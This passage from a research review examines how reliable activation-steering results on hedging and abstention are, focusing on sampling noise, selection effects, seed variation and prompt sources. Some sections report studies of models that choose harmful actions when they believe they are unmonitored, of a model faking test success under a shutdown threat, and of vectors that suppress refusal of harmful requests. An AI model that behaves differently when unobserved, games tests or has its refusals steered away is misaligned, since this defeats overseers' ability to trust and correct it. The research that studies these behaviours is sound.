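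Both measures need only the training activations, so a researcher could compute them before generating any steered text and drop vectors that look unpromising. They predict which datasets will be hard to steer, not which prompts within a dataset will fail. The evidence is limited to one model and multiple-choice questions. Braun also discusses other possible causes of unreliability, such as prompts needing different steering strengths, which would make one fixed strength too weak for some and too strong for others.

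Applying the first measure to doubt requires matched pairs. Itai and colleagues have them for abstention, so they could check how well the individual differences agree. Ji and colleagues don't have them, so they could use only d′.

### The same vectors in open answers

Tan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions partly because earlier work had found that the results generally agreed with those from open answers. Braun's summary of the original CAA paper also reports meaningful effects in both formats, with GPT-4 scoring the open answers. But when Gao and colleagues re-tested three of the published vectors on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in August 2026, the results from the two formats often disagreed.

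The vectors were for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (putting agreement with the user ahead of the truth). GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each scored every open answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers took the median of the three scores. On the hallucination scale, 0 was an accurate correction and 10 was confident fabrication or acceptance of a false premise. On the refusal scale, 0 was real help with the request and 10 was explicitly withholding help.

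Averaged over the two models, the hallucination vector raised the score by 1.60 points (95% interval 0.84 to 2.44). The refusal vector changed it by −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18), so there was no sign of more refusal. The sycophancy vector raised it by 1.11 (0.57 to 1.75). The results for each model are less tidy:

| Vector | Model | Change in multiple-choice margin | Change in open-answer score (0–10) |
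|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | 3.81 (2.86 to 4.84) | 2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 (2.26 to 3.38) | 0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Refusal | 13B | 3.76 (2.90 to 4.70) | 0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 (2.03 to 3.56) | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 (−1.25 to −0.08) | 0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 (−1.17 to 0.58) | 1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |

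The two columns use different units and steering strengths, so only the directions of the changes are comparable. The multiple-choice margin is the log-likelihood of the target answer minus that of the other answer, and the table gives its change at a strength of 1. The researchers steered the open answers at strengths of −2 and 2, and the changes in the table are presumably for 2.

The hallucination vector worked in both formats on the larger model. On the smaller one, it had a clear effect on multiple choice but little or no effect on open answers, a difference that the average of 1.60 does not show. (The two models' figures average 1.5, so one of the printed numbers is slightly off.) The refusal vector had about as large an effect on multiple choice as the hallucination vector, but no clear effect on either model's open answers. With multiple-choice tests alone, the hallucination and refusal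 vectors would have seemed equally successful. The sycophancy vector would have seemed a failure, although it had a considerable effect on the smaller model's open answers.

The answer letters don't explain the multiple-choice gains, since swapping A and B changed the effects of the hallucination and refusal vectors by no more than 10%. Choosing a description of a refusal may be a different task from refusing. Or the models may already have refused most of the open requests, as Qwen3-4B did in Itai and colleagues' study, which would have left the vector little room to add more refusals. The figures are changes in score, so they can't rule this out.

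Errors by the judges probably don't explain the main pattern. On the 180 responses that people scored without knowing the condition, the judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with the human scores, and 82% were within one point. The correlation was highest for hallucination (0.96) and lowest for refusal (0.88). When the researchers computed the steering effects in this sample from the human scores alone, the direction of the effect matched the judges' in 10 of 12 combinations of model, behaviour and strength.

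A more serious doubt about the hallucination result is that the experiment had no random-vector control. The 153 prompts, two models and three steering strengths (including zero) account for all 918 responses. The experiment therefore shows that adding this vector increases fabrication in the 13B model, but not that the increase depends on the vector's direction.

### What carries over to hedging

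The anti-steerable shares for other traits provide no useful estimate for hedging. They ranged from 3% to 50% on a single model with a single method, with much of the variation depending on which behaviour was steered. The share for hedging could fall outside that range.

For abstention, the nearest figure comes from Che and Li, whose steering turned 13 abstentions into answers. That is about 10% of the 132 questions on which the model originally abstained. The share of all 400 questions is more encouraging, at about 3%, but most of those started as answers and so could not show a shift in the wrong direction. The count also includes only complete changes of behaviour.

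The disagreement between formats is more likely to carry over, because the features that made Mazzaccara and colleagues' model express doubt in words had almost no effect on its confidence ratings. A researcher who wants a model to hedge in ordinary conversation should therefore test it on open answers, and treat a shift between multiple-choice options as a separate result.

The hallucination vector is the closest of the three to doubt. Subtracting it might make a model correct false premises or admit ignorance, and so produce the abstentions that other researchers have sought directly. Gao and colleagues found that adding the vector increased fabrication, but this doesn't show that subtracting it would have these effects. A large effect in one direction need not come with an equally large effect in the other. In Gemma, for example, Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-entity latent raised abstention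 far more than their known-entity latent lowered it.

Measuring the share of anti-steerable prompts is also harder for hedging than for multiple choice. A researcher can compute m exactly for a multiple-choice prompt, but has to estimate the probability of hedging from sampled responses. Suppose steering raises that probability from 20% to 30% on every prompt, so that no prompt is truly anti-steerable. With 20 samples per condition, the steered model would still hedge less often than the unsteered one on about 18% of prompts by chance. Before reporting a share of prompts that moved the wrong way, a researcher should estimate the share that sampling noise alone would produce, or resample those prompts and check which ones move the wrong way again.

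## Vectors and effects found on a single prompt

Researchers usually compute a steering vector from dozens or thousands of prompts, but they can also train one on a single prompt. Some vectors trained this way work on many other prompts. Conversely, a vector built from plenty of data sometimes seems to change the model's behaviour on only one prompt out of many. That effect may be real, or it may be an artefact of searching through many prompts and settings.

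### Training a vector on one example

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) trained steering vectors on one example each, and Dunefsky summarises the results in a forum post, *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* The researcher chooses a prompt and a target text, adds a vector v to the activations at one layer, and calculates P, the probability that the steered model responds to the prompt with the target text. P is the product of the probabilities of the target's tokens, each calculated given the ones before it. Gradient descent then adjusts v towards one of two goals:

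promotion: maximise log P

suppression: maximise log(1 − P)

Mixed training promotes one text and suppresses another. For example, on a question about an invented novel, it could promote "I don't know of a novel with that title" and suppress "The author is". Dunefsky and Cohan didn't train vectors for hedging or abstention, but the method would be the same.

Training on one example puts few constraints on v. In Gemma 2 2B, v has 2,304 coordinates, and many combinations of them could make one text likely after one prompt. Vectors trained on different examples pointed in very different directions. Training doesn't require v to work on a second prompt, so researchers have to test whether it does.

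The clearest success involved Poser, a set of models built for testing ways to detect deception. The model that Dunefsky and Cohan studied reads fictional scenarios and chooses a harmful action if the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring it, and a harmless action otherwise. They trained each vector on a single monitored prompt, on which the model behaves well, then tested it on new scenarios. These are the results for the best vector:

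| Edit | Scenario | Intended result | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector | Monitored | Harmful choice | 93.4% |
| Subtract the vector | Unmonitored | Harmless choice | 83.4% |
| Subtract the vector | Monitored | No change | 1.1% |
| Add the vector | Unmonitored | No change | 15.9% |

The last two rows are needed to interpret the first two. At later layers, Dunefsky found a vector that reversed the model's choice on every prompt. This vector would score 100% in the first two rows despite having nothing to do with harm, and the last two rows would show this.

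Dunefsky and Cohan picked this vector by its test results, so the figures may be slightly too high. But the median result among the longer vectors they trained was also good. The results are strong evidence that a vector trained on one prompt can work on others, at least when the others are new scenarios of the same form, in which the model chooses between two options.

### Good and bad training examples

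Refusal was less predictable. Dunefsky and Cohan trained 24 vectors to make Gemma 2 2B refuse less often and tested them on new requests. The best vector worked on nearly all the requests, but only three of the 24 worked on a large majority. A researcher who trained one vector in the same way would therefore have about a one in eight chance of getting one that worked on a large majority. Training ten would raise the chance of getting at least one to about 74%, if the results were independent, but the researcher would still have to identify it without using the test prompts.

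An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that this is feasible. Dunefsky and Cohan trained a single vector, then used a handful of validation prompts to evaluate it and set its strength before testing it. In the test, it worked on almost every request. Starting the response with words similar to the target text, without steering, worked much less often, so the vector evidently did more than insert a phrase.

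Another experiment is more relevant to scoring doubt. When Gemma's response begins with a false statement, such as that Einstein is best known as a musician, the model usually continues with "Just kidding!" and corrects itself. Vectors trained on one example to prevent this removed "Just kidding!" and similar phrases from every response, but the model still switched to the correct facts, now without any warning. Scoring the responses by searching for those phrases would show complete success, while scoring them on whether the model stood by the false statement would show complete failure.

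Dunefsky and Cohan compared responses that kept to the false story with ones that abruptly switched to the truth. They measured each response's surprisal, which is the negative log probability that the base model assigns to each token, averaged over the response. Responses that kept to the false story had much higher surprisal. Dunefsky concludes that the base model can already recover from a false statement. Surprisal doesn't show whether steering removed this behaviour, because that depends on what counts as a retraction.

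Dunefsky also discusses a report by Alex Turner's group at Google DeepMind, in which optimised vectors for a Gemini 1.5 model no longer beat prompting on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Dunefsky replies that steering matters most when a deceptive model would not follow the prompt. That argument is weaker for hedging, because ordinary models often express more doubt when told to.

SAE latents can also be found using a single prompt. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used one handwritten prompt to find latents for refusal. Amplifying them made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more unsafe requests on two benchmarks. But the paper's summary reports worse performance on several other benchmarks, even on safe inputs.

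More training examples don't guarantee generalisation either. *Beyond Owls* (2026) optimised a vector on 48,000 examples of a task with four whole numbers as input. The vector worked on new inputs of the same kind but failed when the same numbers were written as English words. The variety of the examples probably matters more than how many there are.

### One question out of eighteen

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report effects largely confined to one prompt. They added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. To check whether steering made the models say "yes" to everything, they also steered them on 20 unrelated questions that should get a "no".

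They asked each question once without steering and 750 times with it, using ten concepts, 15 layers and five strengths. Without steering, Qwen answered "no" to 18 of the questions and Llama to 19. These are the rates of "yes" on those questions under steering:

| Question | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" | 22.7% | 0.7% |
| "Do snakes have eyelids?" | 2.9% | 11.2% |
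| "Can you smell or hear things?" | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| "Do you get tired?" | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Mean of all the model's "no" questions | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| The same mean without its highest question | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Each model had a clearly raised rate of "yes" answers on only one question, which differed between models. The fruit question accounted for about 70% of Qwen's "yes" answers in this set. A reader who saw only the mean of 1.8% would think that steering slightly raised "yes" answers in general.

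Chance is unlikely to explain the result on the fruit question, because 22.7% is 170 answers out of 750, and a rate of 0.6% would produce about four or five. A plausible explanation, which Lederman and Mahowald point out, is that Qwen said "apple" 75% of the time when it detected an injection but named the wrong concept. They don't offer a similar explanation for Llama and the snakes.

The unsteered comparison is weaker because a single "no" is little evidence of how often the model would say "yes". If Qwen said "yes" to the fruit question 22.7% of the time without steering, a single attempt would produce a "no" 77% of the time. Asking the question 100 times without steering would show how much of the rate is due to steering.

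The 20 questions were also an easier test than some later controls. Lederman and Mahowald wrote other questions in the format of the injection prompt, which tells the model that something will happen on half of the trials. At one layer and strength, steered Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of responses. It agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than either of these in the same setting, so Lederman and Mahowald still see evidence of real detection. But the tendency to say "yes" depended heavily on the form of the prompt, and unrelated questions in a plain format mostly didn't reveal it.

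### An outlier under one judge

*Emotion steering moves cheat* (2026), an unreviewed forum post, contains an isolated result with a different likely cause. The author gave Gemma 2 2B a coding task it had failed seven times, a threat of shutdown, and a way to fake success. The author then trained a probe to predict cheating from the activations and subtracted its direction while the model wrote new responses. Two versions of Claude, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, judged whether the model cheated:

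| Task and emotion steering | Cheating, by Sonnet's labels | Cheating, by Opus's labels |
|---|---|---|
| First task, none | 80% → 70% | 33% → 33% |
| First task, towards "calm and confident" | 53% → 57% | 57% → 27% |
| Second task, towards "calm and confident" | 20% → 27% | 38% → 40% |

Five of the six changes are within 10 points of zero. The sixth is a fall of 30 points by Opus's labels, but Sonnet's labels for the same responses show a rise of about 3. The author treats the fall as an outlier and concludes that removing the direction doesn't consistently reduce cheating, but accepts that an effect of about 20 points in a single condition could have gone unnoticed.

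With 30 responses per group, the smallest size the author gives, the fall of 30 points has a p-value of about 0.02. Six independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 10% of the time, though these tests aren't fully independent, because each pair of results uses the same responses. In this condition the two judges nearly agreed before the suppression and differed by 30 points after it. A change in how the model wrote about cheating could have caused this gap, even if the model cheated as often as before. New responses, with human labels for those on which the judges disagree, would help to test both explanations.

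Neither the introspection study nor the cheating post steered hedging, but the cheating post included it as a side label. On the first task without steering, Sonnet labelled 3% of responses as hedging and Opus labelled 90%. Cohen's kappa on that label was 0.03, so their agreement was barely better than chance. An isolated hedging effect scored by one such judge would be very weak evidence.

### The missing hedging study

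No published study appears to have steered a model to hedge, rescored the same responses under a stricter rubric, and repeated the edit on other prompts. Che and Li did much of this for abstention. Ji and colleagues tested hedging on new datasets but did not rescore the responses under a stricter rubric.

The nearest match is a baseline in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026). The researchers steered gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with five SAE latents that respond to words such as "perhaps", "wait" and "alternatively". They chose the largest steering strength that kept the text coherent and ran the steered model on 33 held-out prompts.

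Steering had an effect on 20 of the 33 prompts (61%) by a loose measure, and a substantial effect on 16 (48%) by a stricter one. This supports the claim that these latents bring out a tentative style on new prompts, but it doesn't establish that the final answers expressed doubt. Two of the five latents respond mainly to words for checking or reconsidering an answer, and a model can write "wait" and "maybe" while it works and still end with a firm answer.

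### How a search finds an effect on one prompt

Searching over many prompts adds to the risk that comes from searching over layers and strengths. If one comparison has a probability p of producing an impressive result by chance, the probability that at least one of k independent comparisons does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a vector does nothing and the model hedges on 20% of responses to every prompt. The researcher samples ten responses per prompt with steering and ten without, and looks for a prompt on which hedging rises by at least 40 points, for example from 1 in 10 to 5 in 10. For one prompt and one setting, the chance of this is about 2.4%. The chance grows quickly with the size of the search:

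| Prompts | Settings of layer and strength | Chance of at least one rise of 40 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 1 | 38% |
| 20 | 10 | 98% |

The calculation compares all ten settings with the same unsteered responses, as most experiments would, which is why ten settings give 17% instead of the formula's 21%. If a prompt's unsteered sample happens to contain no hedged responses, every setting can more easily appear to increase hedging. Selection therefore favours prompts with an unsteered rate that is low by chance, as well as a steered rate that is high by chance.

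Readers of a paper see the most successful prompt but may not learn that the researcher tried 200 combinations. Even a complete list of results can mislead if one of them stands out. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes attempts to correct medical answers in two models. Only one setting in a sweep was significant on its own, and it reduced accuracy. A researcher looking for improvements would probably dismiss that result as noise, and should be just as suspicious of an isolated improvement.

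When a search turns up many apparent effects, the researcher can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the findings. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies this to unsteered models. In one task, an automated auditor looks for topics, such as the cause of the Bronze Age collapse, on which a model states disputed claims without hedging, and tests whether the unhedged rate exceeds 33%. A test of steering would need to compare the steered rate with the unsteered rate on the same prompt, rather than with a fixed 33%.

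### Running the winning prompt again

To test whether the winning result was luck, the researcher can draw, say, 50 new responses to that prompt with steering and 50 without, changing nothing else. If the vector does nothing and the hedging rate is 20%, the new difference will be close to zero, with a standard error of 8 points. If steering raises the rate from 20% to 60%, the new difference will be about 40 points, with a standard error of about 9. About 1% of chance findings and 99% of real effects of that size would exceed a threshold of 20 points set in advance.

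The new estimate must use only new samples, drawn from both conditions. If the original ten responses per condition differed by 40 points by chance, and 50 new ones per condition showed no difference, pooling them would still give an apparent effect of almost 7 points.

*Model Hypnosis* (2026) uses a version of this procedure to find prompts that influence a model's answers through small cues in the text, without editing activations. For each of the two answers, the researchers keep the two best candidate prompts from a first screen, generate new responses to them, and choose the more extreme prompt. They then discard the results of both rounds and report the chosen prompt's rate from another 100 responses, because choosing the more extreme of two candidates again favours the one with the luckier results.

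Effects often shrink when tests are repeated, even if they don't vanish. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), researchers steered a model towards various emotions while it attempted hacking challenges. They picked out "calm" after a first screen with one seed, where it showed a gain of 6.4 points. The average gain fell to 2.9 points with three seeds and 1.4 with five, and was 2.1 with ten, where the 95% interval included zero. If the first run is among the ten, the other nine averaged about 1.6 points. Calm steering may have a small benefit, but most of the original gain was due to chance.

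In a similar example from the cheating post, a different vector seemed to raise cheating on one task by 14 points with 30 responses per strength, but the effect was zero with 100. Most of the original responses had also been cut off by a length limit, a problem the author fixed in the second run, so sampling noise may not explain the whole difference.

If the effect persists, the researcher can find out what it depends on by changing one part of the prompt at a time. For Qwen's fruit question, this could mean asking about vegetables, asking about apples without the word "fruit", or rewording the question so that "no" expresses an interest. The effect might hold across a whole family of prompts. It might also vary widely, with the original prompt at one extreme and anti-steerable prompts, where steering has the opposite effect, at the other, as Braun and colleagues found for other behaviours.

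Repeating a run with the same vector doesn't show whether the effect comes from the prompt or from that particular vector. Experiments in *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which trains vectors for honesty, suggest that this distinction matters. Some questions were easier to steer towards honesty and others towards dishonesty, but across 500 runs on several models, only 8% of questions had the same easier direction regardless of the random seed.

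## Repeating the result with new seeds, training samples and prompt sources

A steering result depends on choices made at random as well as on deliberate ones. To find out how much a random choice matters, a researcher can change it, keep everything else the same, and repeat the test. Each change tests a different conclusion:

| What changes | What stays the same | What it means if the effect persists |
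|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | The vector and the prompts | The first responses were not a lucky draw |
| Extraction seed | The method, the strength and the test prompts | The effect doesn't depend on one set of training examples |
| SAE training seed | The training data and the rule for choosing a latent | The effect doesn't depend on one learned dictionary |
| Test prompts | The vector and the source of the prompts | The effect extends to similar prompts |
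| Prompt writer | The vector and the task | The effect doesn't depend on one writer's style |

Results reported "over three seeds" usually cover only one of these. For example, Itai and colleagues used three seeds that changed the sampled responses but not the vectors.

### Computing the vector from different examples

Yang and colleagues measured how much steering depends on the training examples, using Gemma 2 2B. For each of 50 concepts, they drew five training sets of 24 labelled examples and built a new edit from each. They scored every edit on the same 20 prompts, using the harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency, which runs from 0 to 2. They call the resulting measure sample sensitivity:

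gain = score with steering − score without steering

sample sensitivity = standard deviation of the five gains, averaged over concepts

The researchers used greedy decoding, so sampling noise could not add to the differences between training sets. For methods that use gradient descent, they kept the same random starting point. They chose each method's steering strength from a run with all 144 examples per concept and kept it for the smaller sets. This isolates the effect of the examples. But a vector computed from 24 examples is noisier and might work better at another strength, so testing the whole procedure would require choosing the strength again for each training set.

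These are the results for ten of the methods and controls:

| Method | Mean gain | Sample sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.785 | 0 |
| A-PSR, a learned edit at every layer | 0.628 | 0.119 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.375 | 0.161 |
| HyperSteer, a network that generates vectors | 0.251 | 0.092 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.103 | 0.063 |
| SAE latent matched to the concept in advance | 0.027 | 0 |
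| Difference of means | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| SAE latent chosen using the examples | 0.009 | 0.090 |
| Difference of means with shuffled labels | −0.017 | 0.034 |
| AUSteer, which edits selected components | −0.017 | 0.027 |

The instruction and the pre-matched latent have zero sensitivity because neither uses the training examples. Among the other methods, AUSteer has the lowest sensitivity, but it also made the responses slightly worse on average. A vector with no effect would also have zero sensitivity, so Yang and colleagues report the mean gain beside the sensitivity.

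Suppose, for example, that five versions of one vector raise hedging by 50, 62, 55, 70 and 63 points, and five versions of another change it by 1, −2, 0, 2 and −1 points. The standard deviations are 7.7 and 1.6 points, so the second vector is more consistent even though it barely changes hedging.

Dividing the sensitivity by the gain roughly shows how misleading a single training set can be. The ratio is about 0.2 for A-PSR, so most training sets would lead to the same conclusion, but about 1.5 for difference of means. If a concept had a true gain of 0.027 and a standard deviation of 0.039, steering would appear to make the responses worse with about one training set in four. The sensitivity of difference of means is only slightly higher than it is with shuffled labels, so much of the variation may come from small changes in the vector that alter greedy responses.

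Choosing an SAE latent from 24 examples was particularly unreliable, with a sensitivity about ten times the gain. Because this method picks a single latent, a slightly different training set can lead to a completely different choice, whereas averaging can reduce the influence of an unusual example.

With the same number of examples, difference of means gained 0.209 in Gemma 2 9B, about eight times as much as in the smaller 2B model. The gain from LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, fell from 0.392 in the 2B model to 0.095 in the 9B model. Consistent results across training sets in one model are therefore a poor guide to how well a method will work in another.

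Yang and colleagues also varied the number of examples, from 6 to 144 per concept. In the 9B model, difference of means and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of their full effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR and ReFT-r1 needed more. More data did not always improve the result. The researchers used one subset seed for all sizes, so some of the variation may come from which examples each set contained.

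The same procedure can be used for hedging, though the figures don't carry over because the concepts were mostly unrelated to doubt. Itai and colleagues have enough spare matched pairs to compute 15 more vectors for ambiguity, 8 for missing knowledge and 2 for harmful requests, each from a separate set of 64 pairs. Steering with each vector on the original 128 test pairs would show how much abstention and over-abstention depend on the extraction seed.

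### Retraining the sparse autoencoder

Training an SAE involves random choices too, such as its starting weights and the order of the data. A second SAE trained on the same activations may divide them into different features. Its latents don't correspond to those of the first in any fixed way, so the researcher has to select a latent again before repeating the steering. Che and Li didn't test this, because they reused Ferrando and colleagues' latent.

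Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, provide some indirect evidence on whether separately trained SAEs find similar features. They trained small SAEs, with 16 latents each, on differences between activations for medical and general text in one experiment, and for unsafe and safe responses in another. They trained a separate SAE for each of two layers in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, steered with each latent's direction, and had a language model describe the effect.

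Some descriptions recurred across SAEs. In the medical experiment, three of the four SAEs contained a direction for cell signalling. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, also found one in those three cases. That method doesn't depend on random starting weights, so this direction is unlikely to be an accident of SAE training. In the unsafe experiment, all four SAEs contained a direction that the judges associated with rejecting harmful requests or withholding details.

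These similar descriptions concealed very different effects. Hiramatsu and colleagues took the difference-of-means vector for unsafe responses and removed the part that lay along a rejection direction. They then steered with both versions and scored how far the model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1:

| Model and layer | Unsteered | Original vector | Rejection direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
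| Qwen, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Removing the rejection direction had a large effect at Qwen's layer 13 and almost none at Llama's layer 23. The layer, model and training data all differ between rows, so the table doesn't measure the effect of a training seed alone. It does show why a researcher who finds another latent labelled "uncertainty" after retraining would also need to steer with it and compare the change in hedging.

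### Splitting the test prompts in half

Using the same vector on different test prompts checks whether the measured effect depends on the prompts. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards dozens of behaviours and measured each vector's effect on 67 behaviours.

They used 96 prompts, 16 from each of six sets, including ambiguous requests, coding tasks and borderline harmful requests. For every vector and prompt, they generated four responses at each of five steering strengths. A judge scored each response from 1 to 4 on all but three behaviours, which it scored yes or no. They measured a vector's effect on a behaviour as the slope of the score against steering strength, averaged over prompts.

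As a check, the researchers estimated all the effects separately from each half of the prompts. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.73 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.84 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.86 for Qwen. Among the 100 largest effects in each half, at least 99% had the same direction in both halves.

Estimates from all 96 prompts should be more reliable than these correlations suggest, because each half contains only 48. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough correction:

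reliability of the full set = 2r / (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between the halves. An r of 0.73 becomes 0.84, roughly the correlation to expect between two separate sets of 96 prompts.

A correlation across thousands of effects can be high even when individual effects are unreliable. Some behaviours changed easily whichever vector the researchers used, and the target behaviour alone explained between 34% and 49% of the variation in the size of the effects. One broad pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse responses, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects. These patterns could make the two halves correlate well even if their estimates of a particular vector's effect on hedging differed. Both halves also came from the same six prompt sets, so the check doesn't cover new kinds of prompt.

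Differences between the prompt sets were much harder to reproduce. For Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues estimated each effect separately for each prompt set and then subtracted its average across sets. The correlation between the two halves of the prompts was only 0.28. Eight prompts in each half give very noisy estimates, so the low correlation doesn't show that the kind of prompt is unimportant. Showing that a vector increases hedging more on coding questions than on ambiguous ones would take far more than the 16 prompts per set used here.

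The 67 behaviours include uncertainty disclosure, evidence-boundedness and quantitative caution, which all involve expressing doubt. Evidence-boundedness covers "hedging or declining when evidence is thin", so it combines hedging with abstention. Quantitative caution covers giving ranges and flagging uncertainty about numbers. The correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 describe all the measured effects together, so they don't show how reliably these three behaviours respond to steering.

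The study reports one result about uncertainty in detail. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness increased uncertainty disclosure, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure reduced thoroughness. A researcher who measured only hedging would miss the drop in thoroughness.

Ong and colleagues found 39 such pairs of opposite effects in this model. To check that selection had not produced them, they identified opposite pairs using half of the prompts, and 99% of those pairs kept the same directions in the other half.

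The scores themselves are less certain. Two halves of a prompt set can agree even when the scores are wrong, because the judge may make the same mistake on both. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the scores it repeated. But when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 prominent behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings reached the preset correlation of 0.70 for only four behaviours, and none of those was one of the three uncertainty behaviours.

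### Changing who wrote the prompts

Language models write many of the prompts used in steering studies, and a model's writing patterns may affect the result. For example, Kimi-K3 edited all of Itai and colleagues' matched pairs, so their vectors could partly reflect how it makes questions ambiguous. Testing the same vectors on pairs written by another model, or by people, would show how much the result depends on Kimi-K3's edits.

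In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested a vector on prompts from a new source, though not a vector for hedging. They studied whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes a gain or loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares someone still holds, from one that is final. They computed a difference-of-means vector from 756 pairs of prompts and checked whether activations for the final outcome in each pair lay further along it than those for the open one. This was true for 91% of 756 validation pairs and for 26 of 28 new pairs written by DeepSeek, which had written none of the original prompts.

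On prompts that also asked for a decision about risk, the figures were 81% of 324 original pairs and 9 of 12 DeepSeek pairs. Twelve pairs are too few to rule out a large drop. The researchers tested only detection on the DeepSeek prompts and did not steer the model on them.

They did steer it on 648 decision prompts, 216 from each of three other models. The prompts asked for exactly two whole numbers, a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. At a strength of −50, many responses left out a number or added extra ones:

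| Prompt writer | Responses that broke the format |
|---|---|
| Sonnet | 106 of 216 (49%) |
| Grok-fast | 70 of 216 (32%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 216 (21%) |

The gap between Sonnet's and GPT-5.4's prompts is far too large to be sampling noise if the prompts are independent. These counts don't show how many failures steering caused, because some prompts may have produced malformed answers without steering. A researcher who used only GPT-5.4's prompts would still have had a much more favourable view of how well the steered model kept to the format.

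### What discarding malformed responses does to the effect

The failures also affected the estimated effect of steering. At the same strength, the average wager rose by 11.80 francs across all matched responses from which a program could extract valid numbers. When Walsh and Barkett kept only responses with exactly two numbers, the average rose by 7.22 francs, about 39% less. The median change was zero in both cases, and steering in the opposite direction also raised the average wager slightly. The researchers reasonably conclude that the vector does not reliably control risk-taking.

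Restricting the analysis to well-formed responses avoids reading the wrong number from a garbled answer, but it changes the mix of prompts. Sonnet's share falls from 33% to 26%, and GPT-5.4's rises to 40%. If a vector raised hedging by 30 points on Sonnet's prompts and had no effect on the others, the average increase would be 10 points over all prompts but 7.7 among the well-formed responses, even if the failures had nothing to do with hedging.

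The distortion can be much larger if hedging affects whether a response keeps to the format. Suppose a prompt asks for a name and nothing else. "Anna Bell" fits, but "Possibly Anna Bell, though I'm not sure" does not. The next table uses invented results for 100 prompts, on which the unsteered model hedges 20 times and a program can read every response:

| Steered responses | True change | Change after discarding |
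|---|---|---|
| 50 hedged, of which 30 malformed; 50 firm | +30 points | +9 points (20 of 70 hedged) |
| 20 hedged; 80 firm, of which 40 malformed | 0 points | +13 points (20 of 60 hedged) |

Discarding failures hides most of a real effect in the first row and creates a false one in the second. Walsh and Barkett compare only prompts with valid responses in both conditions. This removes differences between the prompts themselves, but it doesn't fix the distortion from discarding failures, because the remaining prompts are still those on which steering left the format intact.

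One safeguard is to calculate the hedging rate twice, first counting every malformed response as not hedged and then counting them all as hedged. In the first row of the table, the rate then ranges from 20% to 50%, so the change could be from 0 to 30 points. With the failure rates in Walsh and Barkett's experiment, the range would be 49 points wide for Sonnet's prompts and 21 for GPT-5.4's, so only the largest effects would be clear.

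Letting the model answer freely avoids the problem, because a judge can count "Possibly Anna Bell, though I'm not sure" as a hedge. If the task needs a fixed format, the format should include a way to express doubt, and the researcher should report the number of failures for each prompt writer, with and without steering.
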